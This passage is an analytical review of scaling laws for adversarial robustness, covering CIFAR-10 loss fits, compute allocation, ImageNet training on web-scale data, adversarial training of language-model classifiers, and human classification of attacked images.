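They fitted A, B, E, α and β to the DG runs, then held them fixed while fitting the two quality exponents to EDM runs with 7, 10 and 20 steps. The formula also predicted losses well for the runs on PFGM++ and six-step EDM images, which they had kept out of the fit. Six-step EDM is a fair test of the quality terms, because its FID of 14.26 is about twice the highest in the fit. It is a weaker test of the size terms, because those runs used the same networks and similar numbers of images as the fitted runs.

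### What each improvement adds

The following figures are calculated from the published constants for the largest of the eight networks, with 316 million weights, trained on 100 million DG images.

| Source of loss | Loss | Robust accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Network of limited size | 0.061 | 4.6 points |
| Limited number of images | 0.109 | 8.2 points |
| Imperfect images (FID 1.65 instead of 0) | 0.081 | 6.1 points |
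| Irreducible with perfect images | 0.480 | – |
| Total | 0.731 | |

The total loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of 71.0%. Removing all three avoidable losses raises robust accuracy to its limit of 89.8%.

At 100 million images, the curve is still rising, but slowly. Doubling the number of images from there adds 1.2 points, compared with 2.4 points when the same network starts from 5 million. Increasing it from 100 million to 1 billion adds 3.4 points, and going on to 10 billion adds only 2 more. The 1.2-point gain from one doubling is larger than the test's sampling error of about half a point, but a small change to the training recipe could easily cancel it.

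The six-point gain from perfect images also requires unlimited data. With 100 million perfect images, the same network would reach 74.5%, a gain of only 3.5 points. The other 2.6 points would come as the dataset grew, because B′ is larger for better images.

### Dividing compute between images and network

More images and a larger network both cost compute. Bartoldson and colleagues count the training cost in floating-point operations (FLOPs) and find, to within 1%, that

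$$\text{FLOPs}\approx 7822\,N D$$

In ordinary language-model training, the factor is usually 6. Attacking every image accounts for about a ninefold increase, and most of the remaining difference comes from convolution, which applies each weight at many positions in the image.

With a fixed compute budget, a larger network has to train on fewer images. The loss is lowest when network size grows as FLOPs^0.48 and dataset size as FLOPs^0.52, so with ten times the compute, both should be about three times as large. The avoidable part of the loss then falls by about 24%, and halving it takes roughly 370 times the compute (calculated from the fitted constants).

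Earlier groups trained networks that were too large for the number of images they used. The previous WideResNet record, 70.69% by Wang and colleagues, came from a network with 267 million weights that processed about 100 million images, counting repeats. The best use of the same compute, according to the scaling law, is to train a network with about 90 million weights on nearly 300 million images.

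The compute needed to reach a given loss also changes little near the best network size. A network half that size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss, by training on a little over twice as many images. Once trained, the smaller network takes less compute to run, so many users would prefer it.

### Poor images stop helping early

The formula fits badly when the data include the images from EDM with five steps. To cover all seven generator settings, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a different one, in which image quality limits how much extra images can help:

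$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\left(\frac{B}{D}+(QF)^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta}+E+\varepsilon\ln(1+F)$$

The constants are A = 6.0, B = 7,000, E = 0.52, Q = 0.007, α = 0.24, β = 0.22, κ = 0.6 and ε = 0.04. Inside the large brackets, B/D shrinks as the dataset grows, while the other part depends only on the FID. As long as B/D is much the larger, the loss follows a power law in D. Once it is much the smaller, extra images change almost nothing. The two parts are equal when

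$$D=\frac{B}{(QF)^{\kappa/\beta}}$$

The table gives this crossover for five of the generator settings and the predicted gain from increasing the dataset from 5 to 30 million images. Both columns are calculated from the published constants. The gains use the conversion line fitted to DG networks, so they are rough for the lowest-quality images.

| Generator | FID | Crossover | Gain from 5 to 30 million images |
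|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, 5 steps | 35.54 | 310,000 images | 0.4 points |
| EDM, 6 steps | 14.26 | 3.8 million | 2.0 points |
| EDM, 7 steps | 6.79 | 28 million | 4.3 points |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | 440 million | 5.6 points |
| DG | 1.65 | 1.3 billion | 5.7 points |

The same networks gain almost six points over the same range when the images are better, so the flat curve for the five-step images doesn't show that adversarial training has stopped benefiting from data. The flat stretch in Wang and colleagues' curve had a different cause, because their images had a low FID.

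Image quality also affects how best to divide compute between network size and number of images. Bartoldson and colleagues identified the network that reached the lowest loss at each level of compute. On PFGM++ images, the best network size grew as FLOPs^0.56 and the best number of images as FLOPs^0.43. On five-step EDM images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so most additional compute should go into a larger network because additional low-quality images help little.

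### The 73.71% model

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the law by using it to plan larger runs. Their best model, WideResNet-94-16, has 366 million weights. It processed 500 million images during training, counting repeats, with one original photograph for every seven generated images. These came from a pool of 50,000 originals and 300 million generated images, so each original appeared about 1,250 times. The model reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, the latter three points higher than Wang and colleagues' result.

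A more direct test of how to divide compute between model size and data used WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million weights, less than a third as many as the earlier record model. With the same compute, it could process about 3.4 times as many images, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy, a gain of 0.9 points. Another model's robust training used no original photographs, only 300 million generated images, each used once. It reached 71.7%, so the earlier record didn't depend on repeating the originals.

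The published constants can also be used to check the accuracy itself. In the next table, D is the total number of images processed, including repeats, and the FID is 1.82 for Wang and colleagues and 1.65 for the other two. The predictions are calculated from the constants, with one point subtracted to convert from PGD to AutoAttack.

| Network | Weights | Images processed | Predicted | Measured |
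|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 100 million | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 70.2% | 71.6% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 72.6% | 73.7% |

All three models beat the formula's predictions by slightly more than a point, probably because their training data included real photographs, which the fitted runs lacked. The differences between the models are close to those predicted. This is good evidence for the law up to about five times the largest dataset in most of the fitted runs. These results don't test the limit, which is still 16 points above the best of the three models.

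Reaching that limit by scale alone looks infeasible. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about 10^30 FLOPs even with unlimited perfect images. That is roughly 700 million times the compute of the 73.71% model, and 25,000 H100 or MI300 processors would need about 3,000 years to complete it. At that budget, the formula's best network would have about 3 trillion weights, train on 45 trillion images and reach a predicted robust accuracy of 88.7%.

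### An earlier law with a smaller slope

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a more pessimistic estimate of what compute could do. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the data included a million generated images. They divided the runs into 19 groups by compute, took the most robust model in each and fitted

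$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times \text{FLOPs}^{0.01}$$

The exponent is so small that ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, which would raise a model from 60% to 61.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts a gain of about 3 points from the same increase for a well-proportioned WideResNet, starting from the compute used for Wang and colleagues' record.

Later results far exceeded this forecast. The 73.71% model used about 34 times the compute of the largest configuration that Debenedetti and colleagues trained. Their formula predicts that this increase in compute would raise accuracy from 60.1% to only 62.3%. The main reason is probably that they never used more than a million generated images, so additional compute went into larger networks, stronger attacks and more passes over the same images. They noticed that accuracy rose faster with compute when generated images were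 available.

A model trained to predict robust accuracy from a run's settings led to similar conclusions. The most informative settings were whether the run used generated data, which loss it used and how many weights the network had. The loss and weight averaging made a large difference in runs without generated data, but they mattered less in runs with it, where network size mattered more.

Debenedetti and colleagues' training was also less effective than the best published work. They copied a setup that had given Gowal and colleagues 63.58% robust accuracy, but reached only 59.92% despite carefully checking their code and settings. They suggest that such results depend on small details of training. If so, this affects every scaling law in this field, because a different implementation can change robust accuracy as much as a tenfold increase in data does.

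The fit is also loose. It explains 76% of the variation, and none of the runs has a confidence interval. The formula has no upper limit, so with enough compute it would predict accuracies above 100%. It is a reasonable description of how accuracy changes as compute grows on a fixed dataset, but a poor guide when the dataset grows too.

### How certain is the 90% limit?

The limit is an extrapolation to unlimited data, an unlimited network and a perfect generator. Across the fitted DG runs, the formula gives a loss of about 0.94 for the smallest network and dataset and 0.73 for the largest, a difference of about 0.21. The irreducible loss of 0.48 is about 0.25 lower still.

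Other curves fit the same range nearly as well. For the network with 316 million weights on DG images, the law gives

$$L(D)=0.622+7.53\,D^{-0.23}$$

If the constant were 0.522 and the exponent 0.139, a curve with a suitable multiplier would match the original at 5 and 100 million images. Between those sizes, the two curves differ by at most about 0.3 points of robust accuracy, which is less than the sampling error of the test, but the new curve's limit is 7.5 points higher. The full fit is more constrained than this example because it has to match several networks at once.

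Bartoldson and colleagues regard the similar conclusions of their three fits as support for the law. All three fits imply that earlier networks were too large for their datasets, but their predictions differ at much larger amounts of compute. The table compares the published predictions for PFGM++ images at 10^25 FLOPs, about 7,000 times the compute of the 73.71% model. The predictions were converted to accuracies using the published line.

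| Fit | Predicted loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Power law through the lowest loss at each level of compute | 0.50 | 88% |
| Three-term law | 0.61 | 80% |
| Law in which quality limits the value of data | 0.63 | 79% |

The power law fitted to the lowest losses has no irreducible term. At 10^25 FLOPs, its predicted loss is below 0.56, the minimum for these images under the three-term law with any amount of compute. The predicted floor therefore depends on whether the formula includes an irreducible term, and the runs are too small to show whether the floor is real.

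The two formulas with a floor also disagree about its value. With perfect images, one has an irreducible loss of 0.48, which corresponds to 89.8% robust accuracy, and the other has 0.52, which corresponds to 86.8%. They differ more at the image quality that generators can now produce. At an FID of 1.65, with unlimited data and network size, the three-term law predicts about 84%, and the law in which quality limits the value of data predicts about 79%. For the 316-million-weight network and 100 million images, which is within the range of data used to fit both laws, their predictions agree to within half a percentage point.

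Bartoldson and colleagues also left out of both fits any run with fewer than 100 million weights, more than 10 million images and an FID below 10. In the DG data, this rule removes 12 of 40 runs. The smallest networks did worse on large datasets than the formula predicts, because they were too small to use so many images. The formula adds the terms for network size and data, so it predicts the same benefit from extra images for every network and overestimates it for very small ones. Including the omitted runs hardly changes the constants of the three-term law. E becomes 0.49 and the limit falls to 89.0%, so the omission did not produce the limit.

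The straight line that converts loss into accuracy is another weak point. It fits well between roughly 55% and 71% accuracy, but the prediction of 90% extends it to losses that no network has reached. The line must bend somewhere, because it would otherwise give accuracies above 100% at losses below 0.34. An irreducible loss is also not the same as an irreducible error rate, because the training labels were slightly softened, a common technique that sets a target of about 91% confidence in the right class. A network that met this target exactly on every attacked image would make no mistakes but would still have a loss of about 0.09 on ordinary labels.

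FID is also an imperfect measure of data quality. A generator that only reproduced the CIFAR-10 photographs would have an FID close to zero but provide no new images. In the scaling law, an FID of zero represents an unlimited supply of new, realistic images, which no generator in the experiment came close to providing.

A limit is still plausible. The human study in the same paper separately supports one near 90%, but the scaling runs alone are also consistent with a limit of 85% or 97%.

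### Results since 2024

The 73.71% WideResNet model was still first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, and a June 2026 paper, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, also ranks it first.

The second-place model, MeanSparse, shows that a small improvement can disappear under an attack designed for the model. It takes the finished 73.71% network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 75.28%, apparently a new record, but an attack designed to get around the added operation lowered the figure to 73.10%, below the original network's. RobustBench ranks by the lower figure, so MeanSparse is second.

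*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher score for a different kind of network, the vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and learns which to combine. The largest model, ViT-L/2, has 302 million weights and reached 74.97% against AutoAttack (74.94% in the paper's detailed table), with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. The model is not on the April 2026 leaderboard. The result comes from the standard attack on a standard architecture, so there is no particular reason to expect a correction as large as the one for MeanSparse.

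The transformers depended heavily on generated images. A smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, reached 56.9% accuracy against PGD when Wu and colleagues trained it on the original photographs alone, and 73.8% when 90% of the images in each batch were generated. They also had to replace the usual optimiser, because the smaller transformer did very badly with it. The new optimiser raised a WideResNet's accuracy against AutoAttack only from 67.3% to 67.4%, so it doesn't explain the transformers' advantage by itself.

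The WideResNet formula predicts about 72% accuracy against AutoAttack for ViT-L/2's number of weights and images processed. The transformer beat that prediction by almost three points, while the WideResNets beat theirs by just over one. By a rough count, it used about 1.4 times as much compute per image as the 73.71% model, but that explains only a small part of the difference. At least some of the formula's constants must therefore depend on the architecture. If the irreducible loss is one of them, 90% is a limit for WideResNets with this training method, and another network could have a different limit.

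The same experiments suggest that part of the benefit the law attributes to data comes from longer training. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-L/2 five times as long on the same 50 million generated images, its robust accuracy rose 2.8 points, from 72.2% to 75.0%. The law predicts a gain of about 2.5 points from five times as many new images. Repeated images were apparently almost as useful as new ones at this scale, although the comparison is between different architectures and relies on one pair of runs. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that increasing the number of images from 20 to 50 million brought almost no improvement when the length of training was fixed.

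Experiments with provable robustness support the general shape of the law. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert extended their CIFAR-10 curves with generated images. Certified robust accuracy kept rising beyond 50,000 training images, but the gains eventually faded for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size. Prach and Lampert suspect that the lower quality of the generated images also contributed. The formula has terms for both network size and image quality, and the effect of network size is consistent with the runs that Bartoldson and colleagues had to leave out.

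Two later scaling studies address other problems. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models trained in many different ways and finds that the average success rate of attacks falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. Its average covers random noise, masks and corrupted photographs, which are much weaker than attacks computed for the specific model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalyses adversarially trained language classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights. Neither tests the constants for CIFAR-10, so the best evidence on them is still the few large runs since 2023, which support the predicted slope for WideResNets but do not settle the limit.

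## Evidence from larger image datasets and language models

The learning curve for CIFAR-10 may not apply to other problems. On ImageNet, where researchers have run adversarial training on more than a billion photographs, robust accuracy is still rising. But most of the large gains come from runs that changed the network and training length as well as the dataset. Language models can learn to resist a particular attack from about a thousand attacked examples, although they had already been trained on hundreds of billions of words or more.

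### ImageNet without extra photographs

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 38.61% robust accuracy against AutoAttack on ImageNet, at the usual perturbation limit of 4/255, and presents this as a record. The network was a Swin-B, a kind of vision transformer, adversarially trained for ten passes through the training set.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists another Swin-B at 56.2%, trained on the same 1.28 million photographs but for about 300 passes. A larger version, Swin-L, reached 59.6%. The best result rose by 21 points without any new training images, and most of that gain came with the original architecture. The recipes differ in more than the number of passes, so longer training may not explain the whole difference.

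Small changes to the network also affect robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared vision transformers with ConvNeXts, a modern type of convolutional network. Both normally start by cutting the image into separate patches. Replacing that first layer with a short stack of convolutions made the networks significantly more robust, as did changes to the training scheme. The ConvNeXts, which were pretrained, reached a robust accuracy of 56.3% with 89 million weights and 57.7% with 198 million. Testing the larger one on images of 320 by 320 pixels instead of 224 by 224 raised its robust accuracy to 59.4%.

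### A billion photographs from the web

Adversarial training on a billion images would normally require too much compute, so Wang, Li and colleagues developed a more efficient procedure called AdvXL. Most of the training uses images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels and an attack with one or two gradient steps. A much shorter second stage uses images of 224 by 224 pixels and an attack with three steps.

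The first test of the procedure used a small vision transformer on ImageNet. Shrinking the images in the first stage cut that stage's computation by about 75% and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using three attack steps instead of one in that stage made no difference. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

Web photographs come with captions instead of class labels. To train on them, Wang, Li and colleagues used CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in the same space. They kept the text half of CLIP fixed and trained a new image network against an attack that alters each photograph to move its vector away from its caption's vector. The network learns to place the attacked photograph close to its own caption and far from the other captions in the batch. At test time, class names can serve as captions.

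The table gives their results against a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255. B, L and H are vision transformers of increasing size, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. The larger datasets are additions to ImageNet-1K, the usual version of ImageNet. Each run also processed 38.4 million images in the second stage.

| Network | Largest dataset | Images processed, first stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
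|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K (1.28 million) | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
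| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

ViT-H/14 gained 13.3 points of robust accuracy between its smallest and largest datasets. The number of different photographs grew about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, so the gain was about 1.3 points per doubling. The CIFAR-10 law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a similar gain of 1.2 points for a doubling from 100 million images. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the budgets, classes and networks differ, and the ImageNet run on the largest dataset also processed 20 times as many images.

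About half of the gain in robust accuracy came from higher clean accuracy rather than better resistance to attacks. Clean accuracy rose by 6.8 points between the same two runs, while the accuracy lost to the attack fell from 21.6 points to 15.1. On CIFAR-10, the best robust models already classify over 93% of unmodified images correctly, so improving clean accuracy can add much less to robust accuracy.

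Wang, Li and colleagues report no sign of saturation at the largest scale. But in this comparison they trained only one network size on DataComp-1B, for one length of time. This table would look the same if the curve had begun to flatten between 400 million and 1.3 billion photographs.

Larger networks seem to need larger datasets. Replacing ViT-L/16 with ViT-H/14 added only 0.2 points on ImageNet-1K but 2.2 on ImageNet-21K, even though ViT-H/14 was trained on smaller images in the ImageNet-21K comparison, which would normally put it at a disadvantage. The CIFAR-10 law can't produce this pattern, because its terms for network size and data are separate.

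The largest network, ViT-g/14, has about a billion weights. After training on DataComp-1B and a final stage at a still higher resolution, it reached 71.0% against AutoAttack, 11.4 points above Swin-L. Training took about 12 times as much compute as Swin-L's, and would have taken roughly 250 times as much without the less compute-intensive first stage. The benefit extended to Euclidean attacks, although the network had trained only against maximum-norm attacks. It scored 70.4% at a Euclidean budget of 2, about 14 points above the previous best for networks trained that way.

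*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) connects the image networks to language models that answer questions about pictures. Under attack, the combined systems did much better than systems with an ordinary CLIP image network.

*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher ImageNet score, 71.54% accuracy against AutoAttack, using generated images. If the perturbation limit was the usual 4/255, the two best scores are practically tied, because the standard test uses 5,000 images and has a sampling error of about 0.6 points. Earlier attempts to use generated images on ImageNet had brought only small improvements. Wu, Huang and colleagues found that the training loss began to oscillate, which led to overfitting, and they had to change the training strategy to control it.

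Scores from training with generated images may also be somewhat inflated. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues examine whether large generated datasets give an unfair advantage because their images closely resemble those in the benchmark's test set. Such a gain might not carry over to photographs from another source. DataComp-1B was collected from the web, so its scores avoid this particular problem, but a collection that large could also contain photographs similar to the test images.

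### Large datasets without adversarial training

Most image models with huge training datasets are not trained on adversarial images. Their results show whether ordinary data alone makes a model robust, not whether adversarial training keeps improving with more data.

More ordinary training data seems to do little to protect a model against attacks computed specifically for it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested convolutional networks pretrained on collections larger than ImageNet-21K, including one of about a billion images. These networks were about as robust to PGD and AutoAttack as similar networks trained on ImageNet alone, or less robust.

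The results differ for unusual photographs that no attacker has altered. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) tested networks on photographs chosen because ordinary ImageNet classifiers get them wrong. A network trained on ImageNet classified 10.2% of them correctly, while the largest network trained on a billion-scale collection of Instagram images reached 61.0%. The gain is large, though some of it may come from the larger network rather than the additional images.

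Zimmerli and colleagues made a broader comparison of 36 models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. The models had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests covered six kinds of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent geometric masks over the image
- a second, more varied family of such masks
- objects cut out and pasted onto artificial backgrounds
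- corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the objects

None of these changes is computed from the model's gradients, and none has to stay within a small perturbation budget. The 36 models had no adversarial training against them. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change, so lower is better. Averaged over the six kinds of change and written as a percentage, it fits

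$$\text{ASR}=55.53-3.16\log_{10}D$$

for D training images, and

$$\text{ASR}=141.18-13.39\log_{10}N$$

for N weights. Ten times as many images lower the success rate by about 3.2 points, and ten times as many weights lower it by 13.4.

These effects overlap, because the larger models usually trained on larger datasets. The correlation between dataset size and model size is 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, they got

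$$\text{ASR}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}D-12.53\log_{10}N$$

The effect of data almost disappears under the joint formula. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest lowers the success rate by 2.0 points, compared with 13.5 under the single-variable formula.

The joint formula probably understates the value of data, since it treats every image as equally useful. The biggest datasets are mostly web collections, which tend to be less carefully selected. In separate fits for web-crawled datasets and for all others, each tenfold increase lowers the success rate by about 4.4 points, but at any given size the web-crawled datasets have a success rate between six and seven points higher. A single line through both groups is flatter than either of the two lines. (The separate fits do not correct for model size, so 4.4 points is likely to be too high.)

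The most robust model shows how much the selection of training images can matter. DINOv2-G trained on 142 million curated images and had the lowest average attack success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models came close, but they trained on about 155 times as many images. One of them has almost exactly as many weights as DINOv2-G, so model size doesn't explain why DINOv2-G did so well with less data. The training methods also differ, however, so curation may not be the only reason.

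Training on masked images improved resistance much faster than adding ordinary images. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, for three more passes through ImageNet with masks on half of the images. The success rate of masks with other numbers of sides fell from 38.7% and 46.8% to below 16%. At 3.2 points per tenfold increase in ordinary images, a similar improvement would take more than seven tenfold increases. The resistance carried over to masks of different shapes and sizes but not to masks in new colours, so it was much narrower than what large datasets provide.

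### Adversarial training of language models

A language model can also act as a classifier, such as a spam filter. An attacker adds a short run of meaningless text to the input, searching for words that push the model towards the wrong answer. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied such attacks on Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

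Howe and colleagues used six classification tasks. The models had to detect spam, classify film reviews as positive or negative, choose the more helpful of two conversations, choose the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and identify the longer of two words. The text added by the attack can't change the right answer in the password and word-length tasks, and the researchers checked samples from the other four by hand. A high attack success rate therefore reflects the models' mistakes, with little risk that the added text changed the right answer.

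Without adversarial training, larger models were often, but not reliably, more robust. On the film review task, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. On the word length task, model size made no difference.

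Adversarial training worked quickly on models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from both the pool and a set of 20,000 clean examples. On several tasks, five rounds, which used at most 1,000 different attacked examples, lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds lowered it to below 5% for models of all sizes.

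Sample efficiency was measured by the number of rounds each model needed to reach a given success rate, and compute efficiency by the number of floating-point operations, including those for finding the attacks. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more operations, because every operation count grows with the number of weights.

Howe and colleagues found that models of different sizes improved at similar rates during adversarial training. Where larger models were more robust beforehand, they kept that advantage but did not extend it. A larger model may therefore need fewer rounds because it starts closer to the target, rather than because it learns more from each example.

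Attack strength also complicates the comparison. It increased from 8 search steps at the start of training to 64 at the end, but the largest models trained for only 5 rounds, while the smallest trained for 60. By the third round, attacks used about 42 steps for the largest models and about 11 for the smallest (calculated from the published schedule). Stronger attacks could therefore explain some of the largest models' advantage per round.

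The defence also has limits that more examples of the same attack may not remove. After training on attacks that added text at the end, large models resisted similar text inserted near the end better than small models did, but no model reliably resisted text added at the beginning.

### What attacks and defences cost

Once the standard attacks on an image classifier have finished, further computation usually changes the result very little. For language models, however, Howe and colleagues found that attack success kept rising smoothly as the search got longer, even after adversarial training. A language model's robustness is therefore hard to express as one number without also stating the attacker's compute.

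They asked how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one input, and how this cost grows as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relation is roughly a straight line, so

$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

The slope s was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the computation for adversarial training would increase the computation an attacker needs by only 41%. If both sides double their computation, the attack succeeds more often.

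This describes how fast each side's compute grows, not which side uses more in total. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker uses more compute for every input. On the spam task, larger models also shifted the whole line in the defender's favour. If that continued far enough, attacking could take more compute than defending, but none of the models tested had reached that point.

A defender can also use more computation when the model answers rather than during training. Howe and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that this reliably improves robustness. It requires no new training examples, so a trained model may be able to become more robust without more data.

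### Comparisons that change mainly the data

Three pairs of models come close to isolating the effect of the dataset, since each pair keeps the same architecture. The first pair, from Wang, Li and colleagues, had adversarial training. The other two, from Zimmerli and colleagues, had ordinary training, so their results are average attack success rates. The last column is calculated from the others.

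| Network | Training images | Result | Improvement per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, adversarial training | 1.28 million to 13 million | Robust accuracy, 54.7% to 56.1% | 1.4 points |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million to 2.5 billion | Attack success, 27.1% to 24.3% | 3.5 points |
| BEiTv2-B | 1.2 million to 14 million | Attack success, 25.4% to 20.1% | 5.0 points |

Both ViT-L/16 runs processed the same number of images. In the first stage, the ImageNet-1K run used each photograph about 200 times, while the ImageNet-21K run could use each of its photographs about 20 times. Clean accuracy rose by 1.0 point with the larger dataset, and the accuracy lost to the attack fell by 0.4 points. These small gains come from the only pair of runs that directly tests adversarial training on more real photographs at this scale.

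That gain could understate the value of more data for two reasons. First, ImageNet-21K covers some 19,000 classes and the test uses only 1,000 of them, so most of the new photographs show things that are not in the test. Second, the training was short for a dataset of this size. Tripling the number of images processed on the same dataset added another 2.2 points, whereas longer training on ImageNet-1K alone had brought diminishing gains. As with generated images on CIFAR-10, a larger dataset seems to help most when the network also trains for longer.

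The ordinary models in the other two pairs gained more than the joint formula's 0.46 points per tenfold increase, which is further evidence that the formula understates the effect of data. Neither pair completely isolates that effect. For example, the second BEiTv2 model got an extra stage of training as well as more images. The gains also varied with the test. The larger MetaCLIP dataset lowered the success rate of most changes but raised it for two of the heaviest masks.

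The effect of data alone is much harder to isolate in the highest ImageNet scores. Moving ViT-L/16 from ImageNet-1K to LAION-400M added 7.5 points, but the run also processed ten times as many images and used captions instead of labels. The text network used for those captions had also been trained on a large collection of images and texts. The 71.0% record involved all these differences, plus a larger network and a higher final resolution.

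The language experiments isolate the effect of model size better than the effect of data. All the Pythia models were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens (pieces of text), and every adversarial run used the same number of clean examples. Extra rounds added new attacked examples, but they also involved more training and stronger attacks. Size mattered less in the Qwen2.5 family, and Howe and colleagues suspect that its far larger pretraining dataset, about 18 trillion tokens, is part of the reason. The two families also differ in architecture, training and range of sizes, so the comparison can't confirm this.

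## How well people classify the same attacked images

Under attack at 8/255, the best WideResNet correctly classifies about 74% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly classify about 90% of the same attacked images. The estimate is based on three people and assumes that they would make no mistakes on most of the test images, which they never saw. In experiments with larger photographs, some attacks on neural networks also changed what people saw, but mostly when the perturbations were larger.

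### The images that fooled the best model

Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their 73.71% model, and it found a successful perturbation for 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of their research group then classified both the attacked and original versions of these images. For each image, participants chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They worked at their own pace over several days, in batches of 100 images. They saw the attacked version first, so they couldn't rely on having seen the original.

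On average, the three participants recognised about 64% of the attacked images, around 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the originals. Each lost at least 21 points. The originals are an important control because a 32-by-32-pixel photograph can be hard to recognise even without an attack. The participants apparently misclassified about 11% of the originals, so nearly a third of their errors on the attacked images would probably have occurred without the attack.

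Bartoldson and colleagues also gave the attacked images to GPT-4, a language model that can classify pictures when given written instructions. It got 1,160 right, or 44%. On a subset of the images, telling it in the prompt that some might have been attacked improved its performance by about 5%.

### Where the 90% comes from

The participants did not classify the other 7,371 test images, on which the attack had failed. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of these right and added the participants' average of about 1,675 correct answers on the rest:

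$$\frac{7{,}371+1{,}675}{10{,}000}\approx 90.46\%$$

The same assumption gives GPT-4 a score of 85.31%.

People are unlikely to classify all 7,371 small photographs correctly, even though these are probably easier than the images that fooled the model. If people misclassified 1% of these photographs, the estimate would fall to 89.7%, and if they misclassified 5%, to 86.8%.

The small number of participants has a limited effect on this total, because a group that scored ten points higher or lower on the 2,629 images would change it by only 2.6 points. However, all three participants already knew CIFAR-10 well, and people unfamiliar with it might do worse.

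The attack also accounts for only part of the 9.5% human error. A 25-point drop in accuracy on 2,629 images is about 660 extra mistakes, or 6.6% of the test set. The other three points come from photographs that participants would have misclassified without any attack.

### Images that no longer show their original class

An adversarial image is invalid if people can no longer see its original class. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants, one of which was GPT-4, classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. A single correct answer without high confidence was not enough, because a participant who can't see the class may still guess it. By this rule, 1,902 of the 2,629 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

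Some of the invalid images are ambiguous and show no recognisable object. One participant described the attack as "blurring part of the object/class into the background". Others are deceptive, meaning that most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. In one example, an attacked photograph of a horse looks like a dog. Deceptive images make up 39% of the invalid ones, or about 280.

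A forced choice between a few classes can exaggerate this kind of agreement. Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people can reliably predict the labels networks give adversarial images, including ones that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), finding that agreement was weak and depended heavily on the choice of images and the answers offered. When they controlled for such factors, agreement dropped to near chance.

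Random guessing alone can't explain the deceptive CIFAR-10 images. If three people picked among the ten classes at random, at least two would match the network's wrong answer on only about 3% of images. Educated guesses may account for part of the 39%, though, because someone who sees a blurred animal will choose an animal, and so will the network.

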